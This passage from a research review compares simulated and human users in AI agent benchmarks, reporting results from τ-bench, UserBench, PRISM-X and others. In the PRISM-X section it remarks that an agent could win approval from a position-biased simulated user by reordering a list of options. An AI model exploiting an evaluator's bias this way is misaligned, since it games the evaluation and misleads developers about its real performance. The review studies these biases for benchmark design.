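If these shares apply to all the failures, the agent alone caused a failure in about 24% of conversations with simulated customers and about 13% of those with people in the United States. Most of the other failures with people involved a participant who was ambiguous, misunderstood something or only partly followed the instructions.

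Real customers are often unclear too, so an agent should be able to handle some unclear requests. But a participant who overlooks a line in the instructions may forget to request a refund to a gift card, while someone who actually wants the refund in that form is less likely to forget. Such mistakes may also account for some of the 14-point difference that Zhou and colleagues found between people and the most favourable simulator.

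Simulated and human conversations also differed less in form in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. When GPT-4o played the customer, its messages averaged 13.4 words, within the range for the human groups, and its conversations were about as long as theirs. It was still about twice as polite as people and asked about twice as many questions. The two studies gave participants different instructions, which may be why the simulators were noticeably wordier than people only in the larger one.

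### People with assigned preferences

Both studies gave people preferences to act out. A participant with the keyboard task had to act as if they wanted clicky switches, whatever their own taste. Someone who really needed a keyboard might hear the price and keep their old one, or decide that a quiet keyboard would be better. Participants had little reason to change their minds like this because they would not receive a keyboard, and Seshadri and colleagues told them not to make up information beyond their instructions.

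These experiments therefore show how people communicate a preference they have been given, but not whether an agent finds the option a person would choose for themselves, which is what hidden-preference benchmarks are meant to measure. The programmers who tested the agents trained by Sun and colleagues were in a similar position, since the software bugs were not their own.

Both studies also tested only one agent with people. They show that replacing people with simulated customers can change an agent's success rate, but not whether it changes which of two agents scores higher. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds.

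### Predicting what one person prefers

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied people's own preferences, though for chatbots rather than purchases. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four language models without knowing which was which, on topics including their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. Two of the models had been trained on ratings from an earlier study that the same people had taken part in. After each round of conversations, participants ranked the four models.

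GPT-4o then played a twin of each participant, based on the person's demographic details, a description of their values and a statement of how they wanted an AI system to behave. In one version, the twin read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same kind of topic before ranking the models.

Kirk and colleagues measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. The last column below converts their averages into the share of pairs in the same order:

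| Ranking compared with the participant's | Same favourite | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| Twin, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 56% |
| Twin, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 61% |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | 79% |

The twins did only slightly better than chance. Knowing who the person was may not have helped a twin that held its own conversations. The most popular model was the participants' first choice in 31.8% of cases after the opening reply, so a program that always named that model would have been right about as often as the twin.

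The twins' rankings were much more accurate in aggregate. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's overall popularity from the human and simulated rankings, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.98 and 0.99. High correlations are easy to get with only four models, and the twins that read the human conversations still put the top two models in the wrong order. The results nevertheless suggest that simulated users can reveal large differences between systems even when they cannot predict what a particular person would choose.

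Some of the twins' errors came from the order in which they saw the models. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so each position should have contained the favourite about 25% of the time. For the twins with their own conversations, the first position contained the favourite 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. For people, every position was between 23% and 29%. If a simulated traveller had the same bias when judging a list of hotels, an agent could gain approval by changing the order of the list.

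The participants were not fully consistent either. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of cases, even within the same session. People may be more consistent about flight prices than about conversation quality, but a benchmark that specifies one preferred option probably assumes more definite preferences than many people have.

These results apply most directly to benchmarks in which a language model decides what a user would want or like. In UserBench and COMPASS, the designers give the simulated users a list of preferences, so they don't have to guess. In *ACCORD*, a language model wrote the triggered preferences for the travel tasks, choosing ones that the right option satisfied and the three closest alternatives did not. This keeps the right answer unique, but the benchmark doesn't show whether travellers have such preferences. *PRISM-X* tested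 only GPT-4o with a written profile, and newer simulators may predict people better.

### Which way the bias runs

The rules for a simulated user can make hidden preferences either easier or harder to discover than they would be with a person. Most benchmarks have some rules of each kind:

| Benchmark | Easier than with people | Harder than with people |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | The customer gives more information at once | The customer seldom objects to a mistake |
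| UserBench | The user volunteers a hint if the agent goes too long without a useful question | The user rejects general questions and reveals one preference at a time |
| COMPASS | The traveller says what would make one trip better than another | The traveller never comments on how well a trip meets that wish |
| *ACCORD* | The user answers direct questions plainly | The user hides triggered preferences until the agent mentions the exact detail |

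In measurements on τ-bench, simulated users mostly raised agents' scores, so the benchmark probably overstates how well agents would do with people playing the same roles. UserBench probably understates it, because most travellers would answer a general question about what they want in a hotel. Twins in *PRISM-X* disclosed more about themselves than people did, which suggests that language models disclose more than people by default and that UserBench's rules suppress this.

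The best human evidence on strict simulators comes from the guessing game in *UserRL*. The agents that Qian and colleagues trained did better when students, who gave small hints, played the user than when GPT-4o did. Travellers might be just as helpful as the students, but Qian and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in TravelGym.

It is harder to judge in which direction the simulated users in COMPASS and *ACCORD* differ from people. Annotators checked the replies of COMPASS's simulated traveller against its instructions, not against real travellers' replies, and *ACCORD*'s main results all come from conversations with GPT-5.1 as the user. *ACCORD* warns that higher scores may not mean more satisfied users. Its triggered preferences are probably harder to discover than a real person's, since a real traveller who dislikes three airlines would normally name them when asked.

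If these estimates are right, the contrast between τ-bench and UserBench comes partly from their simulated users. If people replaced the simulated users, agents would probably succeed less often in τ-bench and more often in UserBench.
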